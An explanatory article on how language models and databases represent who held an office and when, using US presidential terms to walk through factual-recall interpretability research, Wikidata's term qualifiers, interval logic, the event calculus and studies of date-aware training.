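# How language models represent who held an office and when

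## Terms of office as facts with dates, and how a language model recalls a fact

A language model is a program trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. It learns facts in the process and can later reproduce many of them without a document or search engine. Researchers call this its parametric memory, because the facts must be stored in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these facts rarely change, such as that Paris is the capital of France, which is true in nearly all of the training text. Others are time-indexed, meaning they hold only for a stated period, such as "Biden was US president from 2021 to 2025". The shorter "Biden is US president" was true for four years and is now false.

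Public offices are the clearest cases because the law usually sets the day one holder replaces another. The example throughout is the US presidency since 2009, with dates from the *US Presidents List*.

| Holder | Term begins | Term ends |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 20 January 2009 | 20 January 2017 |
| Donald Trump | 20 January 2017 | 20 January 2021 |
| Joe Biden | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2025 |
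| Donald Trump | 20 January 2025 | still in office |

A term here means one unbroken period in office, and a handover is the moment the office passes to someone else. The *Twentieth Amendment* (Government Publishing Office, 2002) sets that moment at noon on 20 January and adds that "the terms of their successors shall then begin", so the terms in the table have no gaps or overlaps. Death or resignation can bring a handover forward, as when Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974. Trump is a returning holder, someone who is succeeded in an office and later holds it again. Grover Cleveland is the only other US president to have done this, which is why the list has 47 presidencies but only 45 people.

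### An office as a function of time

Researchers studying factual memory in language models usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) does. The fact that Paris is the capital of France becomes (France, capital, Paris). Someone who knows this fact can supply the object from the subject and relation. The subject and relation are not enough for (United States, president, ?), because the table lists three people who are each correct for some date. Adding a date as a fourth part, as in (2022, United States, president, Biden), leaves only one correct answer.

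Logicians reached much the same structure by thinking about the word "the". *A Comparison of Tichý's and Prior's Approach to Definite Descriptions*, by Číhalová and Rybaříková, describes the logician Pavel Tichý's view that "the president" denotes an office, which different individuals occupy at different times, rather than a particular person. At a given time (and, in Tichý's full system, in a given possible world), the office has one holder or none. Nobody was president of the Czech Republic a century ago, for example, because the country didn't exist. Confusing the office with its holder leads to nonsense. In 2022 the president of the Czech Republic was the husband of Ivana Zemanová, and the president of the Czech Republic is an elective office, but it doesn't follow that the husband of Ivana Zemanová is an elective office.

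Leave out the possible worlds and what remains is a function from times to persons. Call it h, so that h(mid-2018) is Trump and h(mid-2022) is Biden. It takes moments, not years, and the difference matters in a handover year: "Who was president in 2021?" has two right answers, Trump until noon on 20 January and Biden after it. A person's tenure is the set of all times that h maps to that person, which mathematicians write h⁻¹. With a square bracket for an endpoint that belongs to the set and a round one for an endpoint that does not:

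h⁻¹(Biden) = [2021, 2025)

h⁻¹(Trump) = [2017, 2021) ∪ [2025, …)

Biden's tenure is one interval, while Trump's is two, separated by Biden's term. Because of that gap, two shortcuts fail for Trump. The first is to assume that someone who was president in two different years was also president in every year between them. Trump was president in 2018 and 2026 but not in 2022. The second is to assume that a former president never returns to office. A system could rely on both shortcuts and still be right about 43 of the 45 people who have been president.

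The function also helps distinguish three similar questions. Answering "Who was president in 2022?" requires the value of h at a given time. Answering "Who is president?" requires h(now), and the current date has to come from somewhere other than the question. Answering "When was Trump president?" requires the inverse of the function, which gives the set of times when he held the office. Success at one of these guarantees little about the others. For example, a system could name the right person for every year and still list only Trump's first term when asked for his dates. The undated question is an especially poor test at the moment, because "Trump" is the correct answer in December 2026 and also the answer a model whose training text stopped in 2020 would give.

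Some descriptions identify an officeholder without a separate date. Číhalová and Rybaříková take from Arthur Prior, the founder of modern temporal logic, a distinction between a weak and a strong "the". The weak "the" in "the president" picks out whoever is the only president at the time, while the strong "the" in "the first president of the Czech Republic" picks out one individual for all of history. The official numbering of US presidents works the strong way, so "the 45th president" and "the 47th president" both always refer to Trump.

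### From "The capital of France is" to "Paris"

A database can store h directly as a list of names with start and end dates, but a language model has no such list. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which produce a fact by doing arithmetic on numbers that represent the words of the prompt.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary; here there are five, one per word. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe what follows for two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, whose vocabularies hold about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, 48 in the version of GPT-2 they studied and 28 in GPT-J. A layer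 does not replace a token's vector. It adds to it:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

This running state at each token is the residual stream. Beckmann (2026) suggests picturing it as a panel of sliders in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. Each slider stands for a property the token might have, and each layer nudges some of the sliders up or down.

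A layer adds one term from its attention heads and another from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then adds the weighted sum of their states. It cannot use later tokens, so the state at "France" can draw on "capital" but not on "is". Word order therefore matters for dates, because every word after the year in "In 2022, the US president was" can draw on it. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's state by a matrix of weights, suppresses the weak results, and multiplies what is left by another matrix.

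Beckmann's example "Michael Jordan plays" shows how that arithmetic can hold a fact. A head copies the feature for "Michael" across to the token "Jordan". In the MLP there, the first matrix responds strongly to the two names together, and the second matrix turns this response into further features, such as playing basketball or having played for the Chicago Bulls. Another head carries the result to the last token, "plays", where the model uses it. The prompt doesn't mention basketball. The weights store its connection to the name, and the name triggers that connection. Beckmann presents this as an idealized case. In real models a feature rarely has a neuron to itself, but the same reasoning applies when features are spread over many neurons.

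After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token, "is", into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the model recalls the fact correctly, "Paris" has the highest probability. For a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token and repeats the process. Since the output is a set of probabilities, the model can assign substantial probability to both Trump and Biden when given a prompt about the presidency.

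### Three ways to intervene

Researchers find out which vectors the answer depends on by changing something in the middle of the computation and seeing what happens to the output, because inspecting the vectors doesn't reveal this.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Meng and colleagues used an early form of it on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran the prompt normally, ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and then repeated the noisy run with a single state restored to its clean value. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that state matters. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7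 of those points. For offices, a neater test is to copy a state from "In 2018, the US president was" into "In 2022, the US president was" and check whether the answer changes from "Biden" to "Trump". Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, build their pairs this way, changing only the year, so any shift in the answer must come from information about the date.

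Attention knockout blocks a path between two tokens. In the prompt "The capital of France is", if blocking the path from "France" to "is" makes the probability of "Paris" fall sharply, then the model needed information that passed directly between those tokens. Geva and colleagues, who introduced the method, blocked several neighbouring layers at a time (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), because information can pass through another layer when only one is blocked. They acknowledge that some information may already have reached other tokens in earlier layers.

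Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero. For instance, in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) zero out a single attention head and compare the probability of the right name before and after on prompts like "In 2004, the president of South Korea was".

### The three-stage account of recall

Geva and colleagues used knockout and ablation to develop what became the standard picture of factual recall. For each model, they worked with about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly.

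Recall begins with subject enrichment, in which the state at the subject's last token gains related information from layer to layer. When the researchers converted the state for "Iron Man" in GPT-2 into its 50 nearest vocabulary tokens, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark", and across subjects close to half of such tokens were plausible attributes. Most of this information comes from the early MLPs. Zeroing ten consecutive MLPs cut the share of related tokens by about 88 percent, against less than 30 percent for the attention sublayers. Meanwhile the relation, the "capital of" part of the prompt, passes to the final token. Blocking that transfer lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35 to 45 percent. Finally, in the middle and upper layers, attention heads at the final token use the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject. Blocking access to the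 subject there lowered that probability by up to 60 percent. The correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens suggested by the subject's state, but first in the attention output. The researchers found this kind of extraction for 68 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, so the account leaves many answers unexplained even in their own tests.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in recalling facts in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that could process a subject and still give the right answer. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the set nearly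 always had several layers, often with unused layers in between, and for about 80 percent of facts a different set also worked. It is unclear whether the models normally use these alternative sets, but their existence makes it hard to say that a fact is stored in one place. Ablation results also need careful interpretation, since a model may still answer correctly after a part is removed only because another part has compensated.

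*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more radical alternative. In a one-layer transformer trained on artificial facts, the subject's initial vector already contained all its attributes superimposed, and the MLP picked out the one that the relation called for. The MLP had learned only how to select, so when the researchers gave the subjects suitable new vectors encoding entirely new facts, it handled those as well without being changed. Because this was a one-layer toy model, the result shows what a transformer can do more than what large commercial models actually do.

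These accounts disagree about where the facts are, but in all of them the relation selects the object. That is enough when the subject and relation determine a single object, as they do for the capital of France. Niwa and colleagues point out that earlier studies of recall assumed that the subject and relation always do this. Their counterexample is the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, who played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. For the presidency, enrichment could put Obama, Trump and Biden together in the state for "United States", and the relation could then filter out everything that isn't a president, leaving all three names. But the three-stage account has no step where "in 2022" would favour Biden over the other two. Niwa and colleagues add such a step for prompts that state a year.

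## How databases record who held an office and when

A database stores dates beside names, so it can return Biden for 2022 by comparing that year with the dates in each entry. Whether this works depends on what the designers treat as one entry. If each person has one entry with a single start and end date, the database can't correctly record Trump's return in 2025, though it gives correct answers for almost every other president.

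### One row per office, per person or per term

The simplest design stores only the current holder of each office. In 2018 the entry for the US presidency is "Trump". On 20 January 2021 someone overwrites it with "Biden", and four years later with "Trump" again. The entry is correct after each change, but the database has no record that Obama or Biden held the office, and the 2026 entry is identical to the 2018 one. A query about who was president in 2022 can only return the current value.

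Suppose the designers add dates and keep one row for each person in each office. To find the president at time t, a query selects the rows where start ≤ t < end. This works until 20 January 2025, when Trump needs a second row and already has one. The database might refuse the new row, or overwrite the old one. Or it might keep the earliest start and the latest end, which produces this:

| Person | Start | End |
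|---|---|---|
| Obama | 2009 | 2017 |
| Trump | 2017 | still in office |
| Biden | 2021 | 2025 |

The query for mid-2022 now returns two presidents, because Trump's merged interval covers Biden's whole term. The same error appears in The Candidate's *Grover Cleveland*, a web profile that gives his presidency as 1885–1897. That range includes Benjamin Harrison's four years, although the page also lists Cleveland's two terms correctly. It has separate fields for the first inauguration and the end of the final term, so a template probably joined the two. Only experiments can show whether language models make the same error.

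The remedy is one row per term, as in the table of presidents since 2009. Here is what each design returns for three dates:

| Design | Mid-2018 | Mid-2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One current value | Trump | Trump | Trump |
| One row per person, new term refused | Trump | Biden | nobody |
| One row per person, old term overwritten | nobody | Biden | Trump |
| One row per person, terms merged | Trump | Trump and Biden | Trump |
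| One row per term | Trump | Biden | Trump |

Only the last row is entirely correct. Questions about 2018 and 2026 alone would not reveal the merged interval, or even the lack of any history.

### Valid time and recording time

The dates so far give valid time, the period when a fact is true in the world. A database can also store recording time, the date when someone entered the fact (database researchers usually call this transaction time). The two often differ. OpenSanctions' *Statements* includes a description of Trump as president "2017–2021, 2025–present", taken from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. OpenSanctions first recorded that description on 29 January 2025, nine days after the second term began. Wikidata's editors may have written it earlier, since each database has its own recording times.

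The next table shows both kinds of time. The recording dates are invented, and so is the clerk's error in row 3, which starts Biden's term a day late.

| Row | Holder | Start | End | Entered | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trump | 20 Jan 2017 | open | 20 Jan 2017 | 20 Jan 2021 |
| 2 | Trump | 20 Jan 2017 | 20 Jan 2021 | 20 Jan 2021 | – |
| 3 | Biden | 21 Jan 2021 | open | 20 Jan 2021 | 3 Feb 2021 |
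| 4 | Biden | 20 Jan 2021 | open | 3 Feb 2021 | 20 Jan 2025 |
| 5 | Biden | 20 Jan 2021 | 20 Jan 2025 | 20 Jan 2025 | – |
| 6 | Trump | 20 Jan 2025 | open | 20 Jan 2025 | – |

Nobody ever deletes a row. When the clerk changes something, the old row gets a withdrawal date and a new row takes over. The function h, which gave the holder at a time t, now needs a second argument r for the state of the database:

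h(t, r) = the holder at time t, according to the rows in force at time r

With t = mid-2022 and r = mid-2020, the answer is Trump, because only row 1 was in force in mid-2020 and its end is open. With the same t and r = mid-2026, row 5 gives Biden. Both answers are about who held the office in mid-2022, but they come from the records as they stood at different times.

The clerk's correction works the same way. With r set to 25 January 2021, the database lists no president for the evening of 20 January 2021, because row 2 has ended and row 3 has not begun. With r set to any date from 3 February on, it lists Biden. An auditor can still reconstruct the faulty answer. Rows 1 and 3 both have withdrawal dates, although row 1 was correct until the situation changed and row 3 was wrong from the start. Theorists of belief change treat updating after a change and correcting an error as different operations,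 but the table records both in the same way.

A model's training cutoff is roughly equivalent to r. A database last edited in mid-2020 and a model whose training text stops there both lack Biden's inauguration because it happened later. But someone can look up the newest entry in the database and see that it is out of date. They can also query the database as it stood at any earlier r, because every row has its dates. A model's training text mixes sentences written under Obama with sentences written under Trump, often with no indication of the year, and training does not produce a column of entry dates from them.

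A copy of Wikidata's *Talk:Q11696*, made while Biden was president, is a real example of a frozen database. Its list of officeholders ends with Biden, "2021-01-20 –", and includes Trump only as number 45. Every row was correct when the copy was made, but anyone who applies the list to 2026 without noticing its age will get the wrong president.

### How Wikidata stores a presidency

Wikidata is worth a closer look because researchers take many of their test questions about officeholders from it. Its basic unit is a statement, which consists of a triple and any number of qualifiers, the extra details attached to that triple. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, counted about 1.6 billion statements at the start of 2025, of which roughly 20 percent had qualifiers. In their notation, with the qualifiers in square brackets, Trump's terms would be:

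(Trump, position held, US president) [start: 2017, end: 2021, replaces: Obama, replaced by: Biden, series ordinal: 45]

(Trump, position held, US president) [start: 2025, replaces: Biden, series ordinal: 47]

The triples are identical. Cleveland's entry has had this form for more than a decade: Hernández, Hogan and Krötzsch (2015), in *Reifying RDF*, used it to show why some simpler formats fail. One such format breaks each statement into rows of five parts, the triple plus one qualifier and its value. Cleveland then has two starts, 1885 and 1893, and two ends, 1889 and 1897, with nothing to pair them. Sorting the dates would recover his terms, since starts and ends must alternate, but it would not show which predecessor or which number goes with which term. If one date were missing, even the sorting could fail. Hernández and colleagues therefore give every statement an identifier and attach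 the qualifiers to that:

(Cleveland, position held, US president, #1), (#1, start, 1885), (#1, end, 1889)

(Cleveland, position held, US president, #2), (#2, start, 1893), (#2, end, 1897)

The identifier also affects the links between holders. If the links join persons, "Trump, replaced by Biden, replaced by Trump" forms a loop, whereas links between terms form a straight line. Wikidata's list of presidents includes a check that compares each "replaces" value with the holder in the previous row. It flags George Washington, whose "replaces" value is "Office established". The presidential numbers also belong to terms. Wikidata stores them in each president's "position held" statement, according to an answer to *find rank number of us presidents with sparql wikidata*.

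Wikidata also stores the same terms on the country's page, under a "head of state" property. Its values are people, so it corresponds to h, while "position held" on a person's page corresponds to the inverse. Wikidata defines *position held (P39)* as "currently or formerly holds", so (Obama, position held, US president) is still true in 2026 without any dates, but (United States, head of state, Obama) is not.

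Wikidata uses ranks to identify the current officeholder when a question gives no date. According to *Help:Ranking*, editors should give the current mayor of a city the preferred rank and leave past positions at normal rank. A third rank, deprecated, is for errors and for claims that people once believed but that were never true. A finished term is neither of these, so it keeps its normal rank and gets an end date. A basic query returns only the preferred values or, if there are none, all the normal ones. *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value* gives the example of an undated search for the current mayor of Berlin.

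Giving the current president the preferred rank makes "who is the president?" easy to answer, but an editor has to move that rank at every handover. If the editor forgets, a query that relies on rank returns the former president, even when all the dates are right. If nobody has set a preferred rank, the query returns every president on the list. A query that ignores ranks and compares dates avoids both problems, if the dates are recorded.

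### When the end date is missing

Often they are not, and a blank end date can mean that the person is still in office or that nobody entered the date. EveryPolitician, a site that draws mostly on Wikidata but combines it with other sources, shows how confusing this gets. Its profile of Trump has three rows for the presidency:

| Position | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| President of the United States of America | 20 January 2025 | – |
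| President of the United States | – | – |
| President of the United States | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2029 |

The dash in the first row means that he is still in office. The dash in the second row may not mean that, because the start date is also missing and the row could refer to either term. The date in the third row is the scheduled end of his current term. No row gives the dates of his first term, so a query for 2018 that relies on dates returns nothing.

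In Wikidata, an editor can enter the special value "no value" as the end date for a sitting president, and "unknown value" for an official who is known to have left office but on an unknown day. If sources narrow the day down, the editor can add qualifiers for the earliest and latest possible dates. *IA-RAG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves documents for language models and uses a cruder method, a flag that marks an interval's dates as uncertain.

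Even when a blank end date clearly means "still in office", it applies only to the time it was recorded. Biden's blank end date in the old Wikidata list is evidence that he was president when someone made the copy. Using it to answer a question about 2026 requires assuming that nothing has changed since.

### Relations between terms

Some errors show up when a program compares the rows with one another. In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen listed thirteen ways in which two intervals can stand to each other. Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner (2016), in *Allen's Interval Calculus*, define them by the order of the endpoints. Three matter most for offices, with X⁻ and X⁺ for the start and end of interval X:

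| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X before Y | X⁺ < Y⁻ | Trump's first term and his second |
| X meets Y | X⁺ = Y⁻ | Trump's first term and Biden's |
| X overlaps Y | X⁻ < Y⁻ < X⁺ < Y⁺ | Trump's first term and Biden's, if a clerk dated Biden's start to 2020 |

If an office has one holder at a time, one of any two terms must come before the other or meet it. Trump's merged interval breaks this rule because Biden's term falls inside it, a relation Allen called "during". If the office is also never vacant, each term must meet the next. A program can also use these relations to decide whether to join two rows for the same person. Obama's two terms meet in January 2013, so the program can combine them into 2009–2017. Trump's first term comes before his second without meeting it, so those rows must stay separate.

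None of these constraints holds for every office. San Marino always has two heads of state, the Captains Regent, whose terms coincide, so a rule allowing only one holder at a time would reject correct rows. Vacancies are also common. Gerald Ford went from vice president to president on 9 August 1974, and KidzSearch's *List of presidents of the United States* shows the vice presidency vacant until 19 December. A program that assumes no gaps would extend one vice president's term to cover those four months.

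Researchers who want clean test questions often leave out vacancies and shared offices. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,746 handovers from Wikidata, covering heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. It includes a handover only if the second term began when the first ended, the office had a single holder and the earlier holder had served for a minimum time. The new term also had to start between 2010 and 2024, which excludes Trump's return to office in 2025. These filters give each question one right answer, but results on the benchmark can't show how a model handles vacancies or shared offices.

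### Deriving the terms from events

A database can store events instead of terms of office. In *A logic-based calculus of events*, Kowalski and Sergot (1986) proposed the event calculus, a system for recording events and deriving from them what was true when. Kowalski later named database updates as one of its main intended uses. The version below comes from Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained*.

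Anything that can change over time, such as President(Trump), is a fluent. Two rules say how an inauguration affects the presidency:

Initiates(Inaugurate(p), President(p), t)

Terminates(Inaugurate(p), President(q), t) if p ≠ q

In words, inaugurating someone starts that person's presidency and ends anyone else's. Obama's second inauguration in 2013 therefore ends nothing. The database itself needs only four events:

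Happens(Inaugurate(Obama), 2009)

Happens(Inaugurate(Trump), 2017)

Happens(Inaugurate(Biden), 2021)

Happens(Inaugurate(Trump), 2025)

Two general axioms do the rest (a third covers fluents that hold from the very beginning):

HoldsAt(f, t₂) ← Happens(a, t₁) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂)

Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ↔ ∃a, t [Happens(a, t) ∧ t₁ < t < t₂ ∧ Terminates(a, f, t)]

The first axiom is that a fluent holds at t₂ if an earlier event started it and nothing has clipped it since. The second defines clipping a fluent as ending it between those two times.

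Now let f be President(Trump). Trump was president in 2018 because the 2017 inauguration started the fluent and no event between 2017 and 2018 ended it. He was not president in 2022, because Biden's 2021 inauguration had ended the fluent and the 2025 inauguration had not yet happened. He is president in 2026 because the 2025 inauguration started the fluent again and no later event ends it. This gives two separate terms, (2017, 2021] and (2025, …), which Cervesato, Franceschet and Montanari call maximal validity intervals in *A Guided Tour through some Extensions of the Event Calculus*. The brackets are the reverse of those used earlier for h⁻¹(Trump), because in Shanahan's axioms a fluent still holds at the instant of the event that ends it. At noon on 20 January 2021, the axioms therefore give Trump where h gives Biden, but either convention leaves one president at every moment.

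We cannot conclude that Trump was president in 2022 from these axioms alone, but we also cannot rule it out. Shanahan's fuller version adds corresponding axioms for when a fluent does not hold. With those, we can rule it out, because Biden's inauguration ended Trump's presidency and nothing restarted it before 2025.

This design lets a clerk enter each handover once instead of typing the same date as the end of one row and the start of the next. But a missing event causes a bigger error than a missing end date. If the 2021 inauguration is missing, no event ends Trump's first term, so his two terms again merge into one interval from 2017 to the present.

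The derivation also assumes that there was no fifth event that nobody entered, such as a resignation in 2018. Shanahan formalizes this assumption with circumscription, a technique that treats the listed events as the only events and their listed effects as the only effects. A state then continues by default until there is reason to think it has ended, a principle he calls the common sense law of inertia. This reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that an earlier conclusion may no longer follow when new information is added. For example, a database from 2020 with only the events of 2009 and 2017 implies that Trump is president in both 2022 and 2050. Neither conclusion follows once Biden's inauguration is added.

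Persistence is a sensible default across a gap of a few days, but not across a scheduled election. In 2020, Trump's term was due to expire on 20 January 2021, but nobody knew who would take office that day. Shanahan's fuller version has a predicate, Releases, which exempts a fluent from inertia after a given event. In his example, after someone spins the chamber of a gun, it no longer follows that the gun is loaded or that it isn't. If the 2020 database had listed the expiry of the term as an event that releases President(Trump), it would have left open whether he was president in 2022 until someone entered the next inauguration.

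## What models learn about dates from training text, and how accurately they place a term

A news report that begins "The president signed the bill on Tuesday" doesn't need to give the year, because its readers know when they are reading it. A language model usually lacks that context, because its training text mixes documents from many years and the training procedure generally ignores when each one appeared. After the word "President", the model has to predict "Obama" in a sentence from 2014, "Trump" in one from 2018 and "Biden" in one from 2022, often with little in the text to indicate the year.

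A short calculation shows the effect on an undated question. Training lowers the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the words before the name are always the same, this average is lowest when the probability of each name equals its share of the text:

q(p) = share of these sentences that date from p's time in office

Suppose that, of the training sentences that name the current US president, 30 percent come from Obama's presidency, 35 percent from Trump's first term, 25 percent from Biden's term and 10 percent from Trump's second. The best prediction is then 30 percent Obama, 45 percent Trump and 25 percent Biden, with Trump's two terms combined because the name is the same in both. Every sentence was correct when it was written, but the resulting probabilities don't describe any actual date.

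This calculation leaves out other clues in real sentences. A model can learn that a sentence about the signing of the Affordable Care Act belongs to Obama's presidency, even if the sentence doesn't mention 2010. Explicit years are rare, though. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole et al., 2022) reports that in a large collection of news articles, only 3.9 percent of sentences mentioned any year from 2010 to 2018, and 2.1 percent mentioned the year in which the article appeared.

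They call the blending of conflicting answers "averaging" and describe two related problems. The first is forgetting. The web has more recent documents than old ones, so a model may never learn facts that were true only in years with little coverage. The same imbalance affects which year a model's answer reflects when a question doesn't specify one. The second problem is poor calibration about facts after the training cutoff. No one can know who will govern Alaska in twenty years, but the state capital will probably be the same, so a model should give its answer about the capital more confidence.

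### Putting the year in front of the text

Dhingra and colleagues tried putting a short prefix such as "year: 2014" in front of each piece of training text. A sentence about the president then becomes a different input for each year, so the model no longer has to fit one set of probabilities to all years.

TempLAMA is a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-gap questions, covering 2010 to 2020, whose answers change over time. The questions come from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata, which had 482,000 facts with a start or end date after 2010. They cover nine relations in which the same subject often had different objects at different times, including head of government, chairperson, head coach and position held. Each relation has a template, which is filled in for its 1,000 most frequent subjects to make one question for every year in which an answer was valid. If two people held a position in the same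 year, either name counts as correct.

They then trained three versions of T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. The first was trained on the articles with no added date. The second was a set of nine models, one per year, and each question went to the model for its year. The third was a single model trained with the prefixes. The scores below measure how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100.

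| Training | Questions about 2010–18 | Questions about 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No added date | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year as a prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix added only 1.5 points in the years that the training text covered. Training on news at all made a much bigger difference, since a T5 model without it scored 17.8. With scores this low, the models had probably never learned many of the facts, so a date couldn't help them choose the right name. The benefit also grew with model size. Across all eleven years, the prefix made no real difference at 110 million parameters (20.5 against 20.7), but it added 1.6 points at 770 million and 2.1 at 11 billion.

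The individual errors are closer to what we would expect from averaging. Asked for the head of the British government in 2011, the model without dates gave Theresa May, while the model with prefixes correctly gave David Cameron. For the mayor of New York City in 2016, the model without dates gave Michael Bloomberg and the model with prefixes gave Bill de Blasio. The wrong names were often people more prominent in the news of 2010–18 as a whole. A model that ignores the year has to give the same name for every year, so it can be right about only one of an office's holders. The model without dates did relatively well on answers that stayed valid for a long time and worse on those that lasted under five years, which would include a single four-year presidential term.

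No version could predict a handover that happened after 2018. The prefix model did better on 2019–20 mainly because it carried over facts that had not changed. Its confidence also partly reflected how likely a fact was to change. When Dhingra and colleagues moved the year in the question from 2019 to 2029, the model's confidence fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for those that had not.

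Date prefixes also made the model easier to update. When the researchers continued training on a mixture of old articles and new ones from 2019, the model without prefixes improved on 2019 but got worse on earlier years. The prefix model got only slightly worse on those years as long as new articles made up no more than 60 percent of the mixture. After 10,000 more training steps on an even mixture, it matched a model trained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

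The method's weakness is that a publication date is a kind of recording time, whereas a question about who held an office in 2014 is about valid time. The two usually agree in reports of current events, but every sentence in a 2018 article about Nixon's resignation gets the prefix "year: 2018".

### Memorizing several right answers

Sentences can also state directly when a fact was true, as in "Barack Obama held the position of president of the United States from 2009 to 2017". In *Can Language Models Serve as Temporal Knowledge Bases?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) turned 639,000 dated facts into sentences of this kind. They then hid the subject, object, start time or end time to create 2.48 million sentences with a blank. About 15 percent had more than one right answer. For example, "John Bardeen received the Nobel Prize in Physics in …" is correct with either 1956 or 1972.

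RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, was trained to fill gaps in sentences and then tested on the same sentences, so the test measured only memorization. The model's first guess was right for 84 percent of the sentences with one answer and 79 percent of those with several. When there were several right answers, though, its top five guesses included only 47 percent of them. Part of that shortfall may be unavoidable, since some gaps, such as the name of a player for a given team, can have more than five right answers. But the model had often learned one answer at the expense of the others, and even its top ten guesses included only 55 percent of the right answers.

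The conflicts also made unrelated facts harder to memorize. The model memorized 97 percent of the other sentences when the researchers left out every sentence with several answers, but only 84 percent when they included those sentences. Handovers create the same sort of conflict when the date is missing. In an undated collection, "… is president of the United States" has several right answers, and adding dates, as in "… held the position from 2021 to 2025", leaves only one. So undated sentences about offices might also make unrelated facts harder to learn. The effect is probably weaker in today's much larger models, because the six-layer version of RoBERTa was affected more than the twelve-layer one.

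A model can memorize the dates of a term and still fail to recall them when the wording changes. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 200,000 start and end dates of positions until the models recalled 99 percent of them. When the researchers changed the wording to "Barack Obama was elected president of the United States in …", the twelve-layer model got only 12 percent right. US presidents are elected the year before they take office, which makes the new wording slightly unfair for them, but that can't explain most of the drop. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to produce 2009 when it saw 2017 in the same sentence, and couldn't do so without that second date.

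In one test, researchers deleted the second date from a tenth of the training examples, and accuracy rose to 38 percent. Deleting it from all of them raised accuracy to 49 percent but left the model no way to learn which start date belongs with which end date. That pairing matters for someone like Shinzo Abe, who was prime minister of Japan from 2006 to 2007 and again from 2012 to 2020. Wikidata keeps the dates paired by giving each term its own statement, but a model has to learn the pairing from sentences that contain both dates.

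A model must also work out that a term includes the years between its start and end. The researchers trained three models on sentences such as one dating François Hollande's presidency to 2012–2017, then asked which position he held in 2015. On 20,000 such questions, the models were right 34 to 41 percent of the time when the question used the same verb as the training sentences. When the questions used "served as" instead of "held the position of", the ordinary twelve-layer model dropped only from 34 to 31 percent. The model that was best at memorizing, which had started from random weights with no previous training on ordinary text, fell from 41 percent to 1 percent.

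### Models whose training text stops at a fixed year

A model may get a question about 2022 wrong because it has confused two office holders or because its training text stops too early. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of models that makes it easier to tell which, described in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. They trained one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text dated up to that year. They built the series for financial research, where a model's "predictions" of 2010 share prices prove little if its training text includes news from 2011. For the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, they used GPT-4.1 to remove any example that relied on knowledge from after 1999.

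They checked for leaks by having each model complete a list of presidents. The prompt names three consecutive presidents with the year each took office, then gives the next year and leaves the name blank. For the 2024 election, it lists Obama in 2009, Trump in 2017 and Biden in 2021, and the model has to fill in who took office in 2025. The researchers recorded only the first two tokens of each answer, so George W. Bush appears as "George W." Here are the answers of five of the models:

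| Text up to | 2008 election | 2016 election | 2020 election | 2024 election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Barack Obama | Barack Obama | Bill Gates | Bill Gates |
| 2014 | Barack Obama | John F. | George W. | George W. |
| 2017 | George W. | Donald Trump | John F. | John Kasich |
| 2021 | George W. | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Joe Biden |
| 2024 | George W. | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Joe Biden |
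| Correct answer | Barack Obama | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |

As the researchers hoped, none of the 26 models named the winner of an election held after its training cutoff. For elections up to the cutoff, they named the winner in 67 of 83 cases. In five of the 16 errors, the training text ends in the election year, so most of it dates from before the vote and none from after the inauguration.

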